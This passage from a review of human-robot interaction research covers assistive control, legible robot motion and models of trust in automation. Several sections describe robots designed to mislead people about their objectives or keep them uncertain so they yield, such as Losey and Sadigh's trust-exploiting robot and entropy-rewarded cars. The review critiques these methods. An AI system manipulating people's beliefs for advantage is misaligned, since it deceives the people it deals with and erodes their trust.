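(The spread is the square root of the mean variance that Kille and colleagues report.) Both kinds of help made people much faster and more accurate. People found the lighter help more usable (p = 0.004), mainly because it was easier to use. The two kinds of help did not differ significantly in people's sense of agency (the feeling of causing the movement oneself), confidence in their own ability, or absorption in the task.

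Both kinds of help raised people's sense of agency above its level without help, with no difference found between the two. This bears on the usual argument for leaving people's variability alone, which is that constraint makes them feel less in control. Kille and colleagues suggest that succeeding at the task mattered more to that feeling than freedom in the middle of the path.

The experiment can't quite support their further conclusion that preserving variability caused the better usability ratings. For most of the movement, the firm controller damped the hand more than seven times as strongly as the light one (velocity gains of 150 and 20), so participants may have liked the lower drag and not cared about the freedom to vary their path. Testing a light controller that still held people to a narrow path would separate these two effects. The claim of equal performance also rests on finding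 no significant difference, which is weaker evidence than showing that any difference is too small to matter.

Every participant received the same controller settings, although some people's unassisted movements varied much more than others'. A setting that accommodates one person's habits may therefore restrict another's. Kille and colleagues propose fitting the controller to each user's variability as the next step.

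## How people respond when they do not know what the robot intends

In the handle pilot, a screen showed people how likely the robot was to shove them. A driver who meets a self-driving car at a merge has no such display and has to judge from the car's past behaviour whether it tends to give way. The driver will drive differently once that seems clear.

Suppose the same driver and the same car meet every morning where two lanes merge. The car is either defensive, yielding with probability 0.9, or assertive, yielding with probability 0.2, and at first the driver thinks the two types are equally likely. Pushing ahead has a payoff for the driver of 1 if the car yields and -4, for an emergency stop, if it doesn't. Hanging back has a payoff of 0. By the break-even rule, the driver should push ahead only if the probability that the car yields is above 0.8.

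| Yields seen so far | Belief that the car is defensive | Chance that it yields next time | Average gain from pushing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | −1.25 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.77 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.87 | +0.34 |

The driver should hang back for two mornings and push ahead on the third. A refusal changes the driver's belief more than a yield does, because each yield multiplies the odds that the car is defensive by 4.5 and each refusal divides them by 8. If the car refuses on the third morning, the probability that it is defensive falls to 0.72 and the chance of another yield falls to 0.70, so the driver should go back to waiting.

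Here the person applies the noisily rational model to the robot, inferring its objective from its actions. At β = 1, if a car yields nine times in ten, yielding is worth 2.2 more than going first under its objective. For the assertive car, going first is worth 1.4 more. The calculation also assumes that the car's type never changes, so a driver who suspects a software update has altered the car should give less weight to old encounters.

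### Motion that reveals its goal

People also infer a robot's goal during a single movement, and the robot can choose its path to help them. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Motion is legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what someone who knows the goal expects.

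Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model an observer who expects efficient movement. After seeing the hand travel from S to Q, the observer gives each possible goal G the probability

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(V_G(S) − C(S→Q) − V_G(Q))

Here C is the cost of the path so far, such as its length, and V_G is the cost of the cheapest route to G from a given point. The exponent is minus the detour that the robot has made if G is its goal, so goals that would make the path wasteful lose probability. (This version counts only the cheapest route to each goal, whereas the full model sums over all routes.)

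Suppose a robot's hand starts 40 centimetres from a row of two glasses, one 5 centimetres to the left of the centre line and the other 5 centimetres to the right. The robot is reaching for the right-hand glass, and each centimetre of path adds a penalty of 1.

| Path | Probability of the right-hand glass after 10 cm of forward travel | Total length (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the glass | 0.60 | 40.3 |
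| Moves 5 cm right early on, then straight ahead | 0.84 | 41.2 |
| Swings 20 cm right, then comes back | 0.996 | 55.9 |

The straight path is the most predictable, but it leaves the observer unsure of the robot's goal. Bending the path slightly to the right makes it 2 per cent longer and the goal much clearer. Planners score a whole path by averaging the probability of the true goal over time, with more weight on the early part. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) still uses this formula.

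The model wrongly gives the wide swing a score of 0.996 because its formula only compares one glass with the other and leaves out the possibility that a person might think the arm is broken. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how far a path may stray from the expected one. In the paper's studies with novices, legibility rose within that limit, but beyond it people became less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

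Legible motion also helps people who work with the robot, not just those who watch it. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, found that it led to more fluent teamwork than predictable motion did. Their teams shared a goal, however. At the merge, if the car brakes early and obviously, the driver learns sooner that it is defensive and can use that knowledge to push in. A planner can also use the same mathematics to choose paths that keep the robot's goals hard to tell apart. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses this approach to produce motion that is clear to some observers and obscure to others.

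### A robot that exploits the inference

Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, study a game in which the robot knows both sides' objectives and the person knows only their own. They call a person trusting if the person assumes that the robot acts as if its objective were common knowledge, and so does not suspect that its actions are meant to mislead. A robot that accounts for this assumption when planning can score higher by acting differently from how the person expects.

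In the example, a person and a robot set a table over two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates a round, but they can't both carry plates in the same round. Each scores 1 point for every plate on the table at the end, and loses θ times the square of the number of plates it carries in each round. The robot's θ is 0.2 and the person's is 0.25. The person doesn't know the robot's θ and considers every value from 0 to 1.5 equally likely.

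Carrying a second plate takes an extra 3θ of effort, so a straightforward robot brings two plates when its θ is below a third, one when its θ is between a third and 1, and none above that. If the robot brings one plate, a trusting person concludes that its θ is between a third and 1, or about 0.67 on average. The person then carries two plates to spare a robot that could have brought them easily.

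| | Straightforward robot | Robot that exploits the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Robot carries in rounds 1 and 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Person carries in rounds 1 and 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Robot's score | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Person's score | 4 | 2 |

The robot gains 0.4 and the person loses 2. That loss is measured against the equilibrium in which the robot does the work, which Losey and Sadigh assume a straightforward pair would settle on. The game has another equilibrium in which the person carries everything, and the loss would be different if measured against that one.

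Suspicion only partly protects people from being misled. A fully rational person realises that a robot with a θ as low as 1/7 might bring one plate to mislead them. With the same even spread of prior beliefs, this person still estimates the robot's θ at 0.57 and still carries the plates. If they already have good reason to think that carrying takes the robot little effort, the robot has to bring all four plates to persuade them, whereas one plate is enough to persuade a trusting person with the same prior.

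Exploitation by the robot does not always leave the person worse off. In Losey and Sadigh's simulations, a person and a robot pushed a table towards a goal, and the person adjusted an estimate of how much the robot's effort cost it. The exploiting robot first pulled the table the wrong way, which convinced the person to take over. This lowered the robot's costs at every learning rate tested, and it also lowered the person's costs. A likely reason is that the simulated people started with estimates of around 0.1 when the true value was around 5. Pulling the wrong way was misleading about the robot's goal, but it moved their estimates towards the true value. When the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's actions, the pull was wasted effort, and the simpler robots could do better.

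Ten people balanced a simulated pendulum with a keyboard while a robot also pushed on it. One version of the robot helped throughout, while the other knocked the pendulum off balance at the start of each trial to get the person to respond. People spent more of the time applying control with the second robot, and the pendulum spent less of the time upright. Keeping the pendulum upright was part of the second robot's objective, but agreement that the robot was trying to do this fell from 5.60 with the first robot to 3.45 with the second on a seven-point scale. People misread the second robot's goal even though they rated their understanding of the two robots similarly (5.45 and 5.05).

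The extra involvement is weak evidence for the theory, because a pendulum that keeps getting knocked over takes more work to balance, whatever the person believes about the robot. The experimenters also hand-coded the knock, so the study tested the kind of action the theory recommends but not the planner.

### When the same people meet the robot again

A strategy for influencing people may work once but fail after repeated encounters. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) tested a simulated car whose controller treated each encounter as a new Stackelberg game, in which the car moves first and the driver makes the best reply. The car's objective rewarded slowing the driver down and penalised collisions. The controller assumed that the driver's objective penalised collisions ten times as heavily as the car's did.

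Forty-five people online and ten at a steering wheel each met the car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Many gave way at first, but by the end the online participants chose to pass the car more often and those at the wheel got further along the road. They had all practised beforehand until they drove at an expert level, so getting better at the game probably doesn't explain much of the change. The online participants' behaviour didn't change significantly at the roundabout. They had rarely yielded there from the start, perhaps because they thought they had right of way.

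Sagheb and colleagues' remedy is to make the robot harder to anticipate. One version of their controller adds random noise to its actions. Another rewards it for driving differently from its earlier trips. The third rewards it for keeping people unsure about its objective, which means keeping the entropy of their belief high. For a belief b with two possibilities, the entropy in bits is

H(b) = −b log₂ b − (1 − b) log₂(1 − b)

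The entropy H of a person's belief is 1 when the possibilities are equally likely to them and 0 when they are certain. The controller maximises its ordinary reward plus λH(b′), where b′ is the person's belief after the encounter. In the merging example, after the car has yielded twice, yielding again would reduce the entropy of the driver's belief to 0.09, while refusing would raise it to 0.86. The car therefore refuses if yielding would earn less than 0.77λ more ordinary reward than refusing. The paper acknowledges that such robots may "mislead" people.

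This third version slowed all five kinds of simulated driver more than the plain Stackelberg controller or the noisy one did. The researchers then had 11 people carry blocks across a room while a drone repeatedly crossed their path, 25 times with each of two controllers. The Stackelberg drone always backed away when the person came within a fixed distance. The unpredictable drone switched at random between a longer distance and a shorter one, and spent much less time backing away.

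Sagheb and colleagues use the time the drone spent in reverse to measure how often people yielded, but that time also depends on the drone's settings. A drone that lets people come closer before backing away can spend less time in reverse even if nobody changes how they walk. The evidence that the Stackelberg drone lost influence over time is also weak, because its time in reverse did not increase significantly from the first eight crossings to the last eight.

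### Planning for people who adapt

The 2025 framework from Sagheb and colleagues gives these methods a common form by describing the person with two hidden quantities. The first, z, is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively. The second, φ, is the rule for how that strategy changes in response to the robot, such as slowing down after the car merges.

a_H = π_H(s, z)

z′ = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ)

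φ′ = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, φ)

The robot observes the physical state s but must infer z and φ, so its planning problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Earlier methods keep φ fixed or leave it out. A robot that models φ as changing can predict that a merge that works today will make the same driver harder to influence next week.

In a driving study, 20 people met three versions of the car 60 times each, half of them on a highway and half at an intersection. The Stackelberg car and a noisy version of it lost influence as people learned to get around them. The car that planned with a changing φ kept people slower in both settings. People rated it harder to predict than the other two and said they had to change their driving more.

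The noisy car's failure shows that random jitter is not enough. People found it easier to anticipate than the planning car, presumably because its underlying plan stayed the same and they could see it through the noise. The planning car's objective contained no reward for being unpredictable, so its unpredictability came from the planning. (The 2025 paper also includes the drone experiment under a new name for the controller, so it doesn't count as a second result.)

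### Trading influence against trust

Unpredictability has drawbacks, and a controller published in July 2026 tries to limit it. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) adapts the two hidden quantities to lane merging. The first, φ, is the driver's belief about the car, from 0 (certain it is assertive) to 1 (certain it is defensive), and it changes slowly over many encounters. The second, the strategy z, is how much weight the driver gives to progress and to safety, and it changes fast. A driver who thinks the car is defensive gives more weight to progress.

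Inferring φ is difficult because φ affects the driver's actions only through z. A driver who speeds up may expect the car to yield or may just be late for work. BAIT uses a particle filter, which represents a probability distribution as a set of weighted guesses. It keeps 20 guesses of φ, each with 50 guesses of z. At every step, each guess of φ drifts a little (typically by 0.07 when it is near 0.5), and its guesses of z move halfway towards the strategy that φ implies, plus some noise. The filter then gives more weight to the guesses of z that best explain the driver's last few actions. It gives more weight to a guess of φ if the attached guesses of z explain those actions well and if the guess of φ fits how the car has just behaved. For example, after the car cuts in sharply, the filter shifts towards guesses in which the driver expects the car not to yield.

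The planner compares 100 possible courses of action, looking five steps ahead. It discards any whose predicted task cost, including the cost of a collision, is too high or too uncertain. Among the rest, it counts the cost of the belief that each would leave in the driver's mind:

C_influence = w_e (1 − H(φ))² + w_d φ²

C_trust = w_e H(φ)² + w_d (1 − φ)²

C_belief = m · C_influence + (1 − m) · C_trust

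The weight m runs from 0 for a transparent car to 1 for an unpredictable one. With the paper's weights (0.8 and 0.2 for influence, 0.9 and 0.1 for trust), the costs are as follows.

| Driver's belief φ that the car is defensive | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence cost | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Trust cost | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

The influence cost is lowest when φ is about a third, meaning the driver is unsure but leans towards expecting the car not to yield. The trust cost is lowest when the driver is confident that the car will yield. "Trust" in this formula therefore means being predictable and accommodating, and the controller does not separately estimate whether the driver trusts it.

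A third version of the car switches m between 0 and 1 from one merge to the next. It becomes unpredictable if fewer than 60 per cent of its last five merges succeeded or if φ rises above 0.7, and is transparent otherwise.

Thirty people drove against each version for 20 merges in a simulator and then rated it from 1 to 7.

| Median rating | Transparent | Switching | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
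| Trust | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Discomfort | 3 | 5 | 5 |

People exploited the transparent car more and more over successive merges. The switching car held drivers back significantly better than the transparent car and did not differ significantly from the unpredictable car (p = 0.81). People also trusted the switching car more than the unpredictable one (p = 0.013, against a corrected threshold of 0.017).

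The switching car was a modest improvement on the purely unpredictable one. Its median trust rating of 3 was below the midpoint of the scale, so most people did not agree that they trusted it. The study also assessed trust with a single statement, "I trusted this AV to behave safely during our interactions", which measures something close to perceived safety. The comparison with earlier methods is indirect, because participants did not drive against Sagheb and colleagues' controllers. The study used BAIT's own unpredictable version instead, because it had slowed simulated drivers about as much as a Stackelberg controller with an entropy reward.

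### Whether the filter tracks what drivers believe

Mun and colleagues report that the filter's estimates of φ were close to the truth for real drivers, with a mean squared error between 0.02 and 0.05. But they had no direct measure of what the drivers believed. They calculated the "true" values afterwards by searching for the φ and z that best explained each person's driving. The search included penalties based on the model's own assumptions, which kept z close to the strategy that φ implies and kept φ close to an estimate that the filter also uses, based on the car's recent behaviour.

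The low error therefore shows that two calculations with shared assumptions agree. If drivers judged the car by something else, such as a near miss in the first merge, both could be wrong. The filter's forecasts of where drivers would go are a fairer test because the researchers could compare them with recorded movements. These forecasts were about equally accurate for all three versions of the car. But good forecasts don't validate φ, since a model can predict the next few seconds from z alone. Asking drivers before some of the merges how likely the car was to yield would test φ directly.

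Mun and colleagues conclude that the car's influence depends on how predictable it is, not on whether drivers expect it to yield. In simulation, they tested a transparent but assertive car, whose cost function favours drivers being certain that it will not yield. It gained no influence. Drivers travelled 1,963 units along the road, about as far as with the transparent, accommodating car (1,958) and much further than with the unpredictable one (1,534).

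The simulated driver's rules almost guarantee this result. The driver becomes cautious when the entropy of their belief is above 0.75 and turns aggressive once it has stayed below 0.70 for six steps. A driver who is 90 per cent sure that the car is assertive has the same entropy, 0.47, as one who is 90 per cent sure that it is defensive, so both turn aggressive. In the merging example, the driver who thinks the car is assertive expects it to yield only 27 per cent of the time and should hang back.

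The variant may also never have seemed assertive to the driver. With BAIT's trust weights, its cost is 0.16 when the driver is nearly certain that the car is defensive, 0.93 when the driver's belief is halfway between, and 0.07 when the driver is nearly certain that the car is assertive. A planner that looks only five steps ahead could easily stay on the defensive side, because it would have to pass through the high cost in the middle to reach the lower one.

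The rule has some support from studies of people. Mun and colleagues took it from studies by Sagheb and colleagues, in which drivers learned to get past a car that predictably cut in front of them. Those drivers could often change lanes, though, and the result may depend heavily on having a way around the car. An experiment with real drivers and a consistently assertive car in a single lane would test the rule better than the simulation can.

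### Whether a robot should keep people guessing

The researchers argue for unpredictability because people take advantage of robots that always give way. A car that no one lets in can't do its job, and a delivery robot that stops for every pedestrian may never cross a busy lobby. Sagheb and colleagues add that human drivers also vary from one trip to the next, and that holding back a speeding driver may make the road safer for everyone. Mun and colleagues restrict the unpredictable behaviour to close encounters and to manoeuvres that pass the collision check. Losey and Sadigh draw their argument from rehabilitation, where a machine that helps too much leaves the patient with too little to do. A robot that does less than it could may get the patient to work harder. A related idea is to have a robot fail on purpose so that a person trusts it less.

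These arguments support some influence over people, but they don't show that a robot has to leave people with false beliefs. In the merging example, suppose the maker announces that the car yields at random, three times in four. A driver who believes this knows how the car behaves but still has no reason to push ahead, because 0.75 is below the threshold of 0.8. The robot with one plate, however, loses its advantage as soon as the person learns how much effort carrying takes. Designers could therefore ask whether a method would still work if people knew about it.

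Sagheb and colleagues' entropy reward has trouble passing that test. It can keep people unsure whether the car is trying to avoid a collision, even though the car's objective does penalise collisions. A car that is safe enough to sell will brake if a driver refuses to yield, and a driver who knows this can always refuse. If the car announces that it won't yield, the announcement is credible only if the car can follow through safely, for instance by closing the gap early, before anyone has to brake hard. If the announcement is a bluff, the car's influence depends on people not finding out, and people who meet the car every day are the most likely to find out.

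Unpredictability also has drawbacks for the people it influences. Drivers in the BAIT study were less comfortable with both cars that used it. In Sagheb and colleagues' driving experiments, the car was rewarded for slowing people down at any speed, even if they were doing nothing wrong. A benefit to other road users could justify some discomfort, but these experiments didn't measure one. At the roundabout, people rarely gave way to the car, apparently because they thought the rules gave them priority. A clear rule giving the car priority might therefore get it through a merge without making its intentions uncertain.

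## How trust in a machine rises and falls

Mun and colleagues asked drivers to rate their trust in each version of the car once, after 20 merges. A single rating cannot show whether trust grew steadily or collapsed after one bad merge and then recovered. A controller needs to distinguish these cases because a driver whose trust is still recovering may act differently at the next merge.

A trust model estimates how a person's trust changes between ratings. It predicts their trust after each task from their earlier trust and what the machine has done, such as its output, successes and faults. Its parameters set how much each kind of event affects the prediction. To fit them, researchers ask people to rate their trust repeatedly, then find the values that bring the predictions closest to the ratings. They usually report the remaining gap as a root mean square error (RMSE), a typical distance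 between prediction and rating that gives extra weight to large misses.

### Faults that linger

In 1992 Lee and Moray modelled operators' trust in a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant. Each operator ran 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. A first model used only the current trial's performance and faults, so it had no memory. The second added the previous trial. In the notation of Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, it is

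T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁[P(t) + φ₂P(t−1)] + A₂[F(t) + φ₃F(t−1)] + a(t)

T is trust, P is the plant's output divided by its input, F indicates whether a fault occurred, and a is random noise. A₁ and A₂ weight performance and faults. φ₁ is the share of trust that carries over from the last trial, and φ₂ and φ₃ set the additional effect of the last trial's performance and fault.

With illustrative values of φ₁ = 0.6, φ₃ = 0.2 and A₂ = −2, a fault in a single trial immediately lowers trust by 2 points. Trust is still down 1.6 points on the next trial and about 1 point on the one after, even if output never suffers. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) found this kind of delay in the plant, where the effects of both brief and continuing faults spread over several trials.

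Because the equation is linear, an operator's fiftieth fault lowers predicted trust by as many points as their first, and the prediction can fall below 1 or rise above 10. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also object that the model is specific to its experiment, since any other task would need its own definitions of performance and faults. Chen and colleagues also use a linear equation for their table-clearing robot, with separate coefficients for each outcome, such as a bottle the robot cleared successfully or a glass the person took over.

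### Reading trust from interventions

Operators of a simulated plant can rate their trust between trials, but a person supervising a moving drone has less time for questions. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes OPTIMo, a model that Xu first published with Gregory Dudek in 2015. It is a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities, and it infers the hidden variable, trust, from the robot's performance and the supervisor's actions.

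Twenty-one people supervised a simulated drone as it followed a highway, a forest path, a coastline and the edges of a fjord. They could take over the steering at any time. They also pressed buttons to report whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and gave a full rating after each session.

OPTIMo can update its estimate every three seconds. It first predicts how trust will move:

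expected trust = previous trust + ω_b + ω_p · p + ω_d · (p − p_previous)

Here p is the drone's performance, from 0 to 1. For one participant, the fitted values were ω_b = −0.0089, ω_p = 0.0153 and ω_d = 0.0029. This person's trust rises by 0.0064 per step while the drone does well. It falls by 0.0118 on the step when the drone starts to fail, and by 0.0089 on each further step until the drone recovers. A minute of good tracking therefore adds about 0.13, and a minute of failure removes about 0.18.

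OPTIMo then uses what the supervisor did to correct the prediction by Bayes' rule. A takeover makes low or falling trust more probable, unless the takeover has another explanation, such as the supervisor steering the drone towards a new target. The resulting probability distribution over trust can have two peaks, which may happen when the drone keeps failing while its supervisor keeps pressing "trust gained".

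For the same participant, the fitted probability of a takeover is 99.6 per cent when trust holds steady at 0.80 and 0.4 per cent when it holds at 0.87. Because the probability changes so sharply, a takeover gives OPTIMo a lot of information about trust. Predicting takeovers from trust is harder, because OPTIMo's typical error for this person's ratings was 0.09, more than the 0.07 difference between those two trust levels. In 72 per cent of the three-second steps in later sessions, it correctly predicted whether this person would intervene.

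### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, need only a record of the robot's successes and failures. They describe trust by a beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. α stands for good experience and β for bad, and predicted trust is the mean of the curve:

trust = α / (α + β)

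Each success adds w_s to α and each failure adds w_f to β. Suppose a person's α and β both start at 5, w_s is 1, and w_f is 3.

| | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| After four successes | 9 | 5 | 0.64 |
| After one failure | 9 | 8 | 0.53 |
| After six more successes | 15 | 8 | 0.65 |

One failure cancels most of the gain from four successes, and it takes six more to make up for it. The effect shrinks with experience. If the robot succeeds on 90 of its first 100 tasks, trust reaches 0.73, and the next failure lowers it only to 0.71. Trust settles in the long run at

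r · w_s / (r · w_s + (1 − r) · w_f)

where r is the robot's true success rate. For a robot that succeeds nine times in ten, the person in the example settles at 0.75. That is the break-even belief for the wine glass. If this person used their trust as their estimate of success, they would never become clearly willing to leave the glass to the robot, although it would pay to do so.

The update matches Bayes' rule for an unknown success rate when both weights are 1, but not when they are 1 and 3. Guo and Yang's method does use Bayesian inference to fit the parameters, starting from values that suit other people and adjusting them as the new person's ratings come in.

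The beta model also differs from Lee and Moray's pasteurisation model in how it treats the order of results. It only counts successes and failures, so four successes and one failure give a trust level of 0.53 in any order. In Lee and Moray's model, a recent fault lowers trust more than an old one. Researchers could compare the two models by showing people the same results in different orders.

### Separate rules for good and bad performance

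Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, return to a linear equation but let its coefficients change with the situation:

T′ = A · T + B · P + G

T is trust from 0 to 100, and T′ is trust at the next step. P compares the robots' recent success rate with a longer-run rate, so it is negative when they are doing worse than the person has come to expect. A is the share of trust that carries over, B is the weight given to performance, and G is a constant term. The model has six modes, each with its own coefficients.

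| | Trust below 0.1 | Trust from 0.1 to 99.9 | Trust above 99.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P below 0 | mode 3 | mode 2 | mode 1 |
| P at or above 0 | mode 6 | mode 5 | mode 4 |

The four outer modes keep predicted trust within the scale. In these modes, the weight of performance falls to zero as trust approaches the limit, and A moves trust back towards the middle by 1 per cent a step. Researchers fit modes 2 and 5 to people's ratings. Because these two modes can differ, the model can describe someone who loses trust quickly and regains it slowly.

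The robots send a new count of survivors only when it differs enough from the last one sent, and the interface passes on the supervisor's new setting under a similar rule. Between updates, the model uses the last count it received. If the robots have found some survivors and then find none for longer than the model's memory (30 to 120 seconds in the models fitted to groups), the recent rate drops to zero, P turns negative and the model switches to mode 2. A long period without updates therefore counts as bad performance.

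Fifty-one people supervised simulated robots searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres across. They chose how widely to spread the robots, and a wider formation searched faster but detected survivors less reliably. They could also earn points by solving subtraction problems. A 14-question survey gave each person a starting trust score, which they raised or lowered in 5-point steps by pressing buttons during the search.

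Williams and colleagues fitted the model to each person and grouped people by their two values of A, one for good spells and one for bad. They classed 59.2 per cent as ambivalent, meaning the two values were similar. They classed 32.6 per cent as pessimistic, meaning less of their trust carried over in bad spells than in good ones, and 8.2 per cent as optimistic, meaning the reverse. These percentages match 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, but no whole numbers of people out of 51, so the optimistic group probably had four members.

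The groups' names don't fit their average coefficients well. In bad spells the pessimistic group has A = 0.988, B = −2.72 and G = 0.932. If trust is 50 and performance is only just below par, trust rises to 0.988 × 50 + 0.932 = 50.3. In good spells it rises more slowly, to 50.1. Because B is negative, worse performance raises trust further. When performance dips slightly below par, the group's average trust falls only if it is already above about 78.

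The ambivalent group comes closer to the usual idea of a person who is quick to lose trust. Its value of A is nearly the same in bad and good spells, but B is 24.2 in bad spells and 8.9 in good ones, so a shortfall moves trust almost three times as much as an equal surplus. Williams and colleagues give this difference as a reason for using separate modes, but sorting people by A alone leaves it out.

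### Kinds of people

*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) applied the beta model to 45 people who searched 100 simulated houses with a drone's advice. At each house, the drone recommended going straight in or sending an armoured robot first. Using the robot took about ten seconds but prevented injury. People rated their trust after every house.

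The researchers counted the advice as a success if following it turned out better than ignoring it. Advice to send the armoured robot into a house that turned out to be empty therefore counted as a failure, even if the caution was sensible. People's trust often rose after successes and fell after failures, and the model's typical error was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Bhat and colleagues sorted people by their average trust and by how far off the model's predictions of that trust were. "Bayesian decision makers" had fairly high trust and "disbelievers" had low trust, and the model predicted both groups' trust well. "Oscillators" had trust that changed rapidly, and the model predicted it badly. Guo and Yang had already found the same three groups. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, also found them among 130 people who steered a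 marker on a screen while an automated detector warned them of threats in drone photographs. The detector was right 62 to 70 per cent of the time.

In that study, disbelievers checked the photographs themselves on 78 per cent of trials, compared with 51 per cent for Bayesian decision makers. They scored lower on the steering task (562 against 695 out of 1,000) without doing significantly better at spotting threats.

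The oscillators are less clearly a type of person. The sorting puts people in this group when the beta model fails to predict their trust, which may happen because their trust really swings, because they judge success differently from the researchers, or because they move the slider carelessly. The method also returns as many groups as researchers request. The researchers chose three because a fourth made the groups only slightly tighter, so finding three groups again is weaker confirmation than it might seem.

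Williams and colleagues group people by how their trust carries over in good and bad spells, while Chung and Yang's three groups depend on how high trust is and how well a formula predicts it. The 59 per cent whom Williams and colleagues classed as ambivalent and the 70 per cent whom Chung and Yang classed as Bayesian decision makers therefore measure different things.

A robot could adapt sooner if it knew a person's group in advance. Chung and Yang tried to predict the group from seven traits, including extraversion and expectations of automation, and were right 70 per cent of the time. Labelling all 130 participants Bayesian decision makers would have been just as accurate. They had also chosen the seven traits using data from all the participants, including those in the test. Some traits may still be linked to group, because in both this study and Bhat and colleagues', disbelievers were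 less extraverted than oscillators and expected less of automation.

### What a rating leaves out

All of these models learn from ratings, and collecting ratings disturbs the task. Williams and colleagues paused the simulation whenever 45 seconds passed without a report. Xu's gamepad vibrated every 5 to 10 seconds to prompt people. Several people said they had pressed "trust gained" or "trust lost" by accident, so OPTIMo includes a probability of pressing the wrong button. But asking less often makes predictions worse. Guo and Yang's prediction error rose from 0.059 with a rating every two trials to 0.085 with one every 25.

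Watching what people do avoids the interruption but can miss changes in trust. Xu's participants supervised the drone over the same routes twice. They took over about as often the second time (p = 0.14), although their trust ratings had clearly changed. Behaviour also has causes other than trust. In one of Lee's experiments in the pasteurisation plant, modelling how much operators used the automatic controllers required their self-confidence and individual biases as well as their trust. The model accounted for 61 to 87 per cent of the variation in use. Sensors that record brain activity or sweating can run continuously, but Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues note that what the signals mean depends heavily on the task.

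A single trust rating can also combine separate judgements. The psychologist Bonnie Muir distinguished the expectation that a machine is technically competent from the expectation that it will act responsibly, which includes its intentions, and suggested that trust might be the product of such expectations. Suppose two drivers both rate their trust in a self-driving car at 0.45. The first puts its ability at 0.9 and its willingness to give way at 0.5, while the second puts its ability at 0.5 and its willingness at 0.9. If both then see the car drive flawlessly and raise their ability scores to 1, the second driver's trust doubles to 0.9, while the first driver's rises only to 0.5.

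Xu told participants to judge the drone's performance and ignore its intentions. That makes the ratings easier to interpret, but a model fitted to them can't represent a driver who thinks a capable car is trying to cut in.

Researchers also disagree about what an overall trust rating reflects. Muir and Moray concluded in 1996 that operators' trust grows first from faith in a machine, then from its dependability and finally from its predictability. In *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the study with undergraduates operating a simulated pasteuriser and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

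### Predicting people the model has not met

Most of the tests above fitted and checked the model on the same people. Xu fitted OPTIMo to each person's first five sessions and tested it on their other five, which repeated the same routes. Williams and colleagues fitted their model to one session and tested it on the next. Such tests show whether a person is consistent, but not whether the model would work for someone new.

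Guo and Yang's beta model predicted people's trust ratings with an average error of 0.072, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for a version of OPTIMo. The ratings came from 39 people who had worked with simulated drones whose threat detection was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable. For each person, Guo and Yang estimated the likely range of the model's parameters from the other 38. They then gave the model the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, and predicted the rest.

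That comparison put OPTIMo at a disadvantage because Guo and Yang restricted all three models to the robot's performance, which excluded the supervisor's interventions that are central to OPTIMo's design. They also didn't compare the beta model with the simplest rule, which assumes that trust hasn't changed since the person last reported it. That rule might have done well, because many participants' trust changed little after the early trials.

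None of these tests covers someone who never rates their trust. Williams and colleagues suggest placing a new user in one of their three groups and using that group's model, but they did not test this. They report that the largest error was smaller for the pessimistic and optimistic group models than for models fitted to individuals. This is weak evidence for the group models, because the largest error among four people will usually be smaller than the largest among about fifty.

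A controller that uses one model for everyone doesn't have to sort people into groups, but it can do the wrong thing for most of them. Chung and Yang give the average beta parameters for each group and for all 130 people. The predictions below treat each set of averages as the parameters of one typical person.

| | People | Starting trust | After 34 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
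| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Everyone | 130 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Suppose people leave a delicate task to the robot only once their trust reaches 0.6. A controller that used the bottom row would have the robot do 34 easy jobs first. The typical Bayesian decision maker would have accepted help with the delicate task from the start, and the typical disbeliever would still refuse it after all 34 jobs. Only the oscillators resemble the average, but their ratings typically differed from the model's predictions by 0.24, so the controller could not count on their trust being near 0.6 when the delicate task came up.

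## When people rely on a machine, watch it or take over

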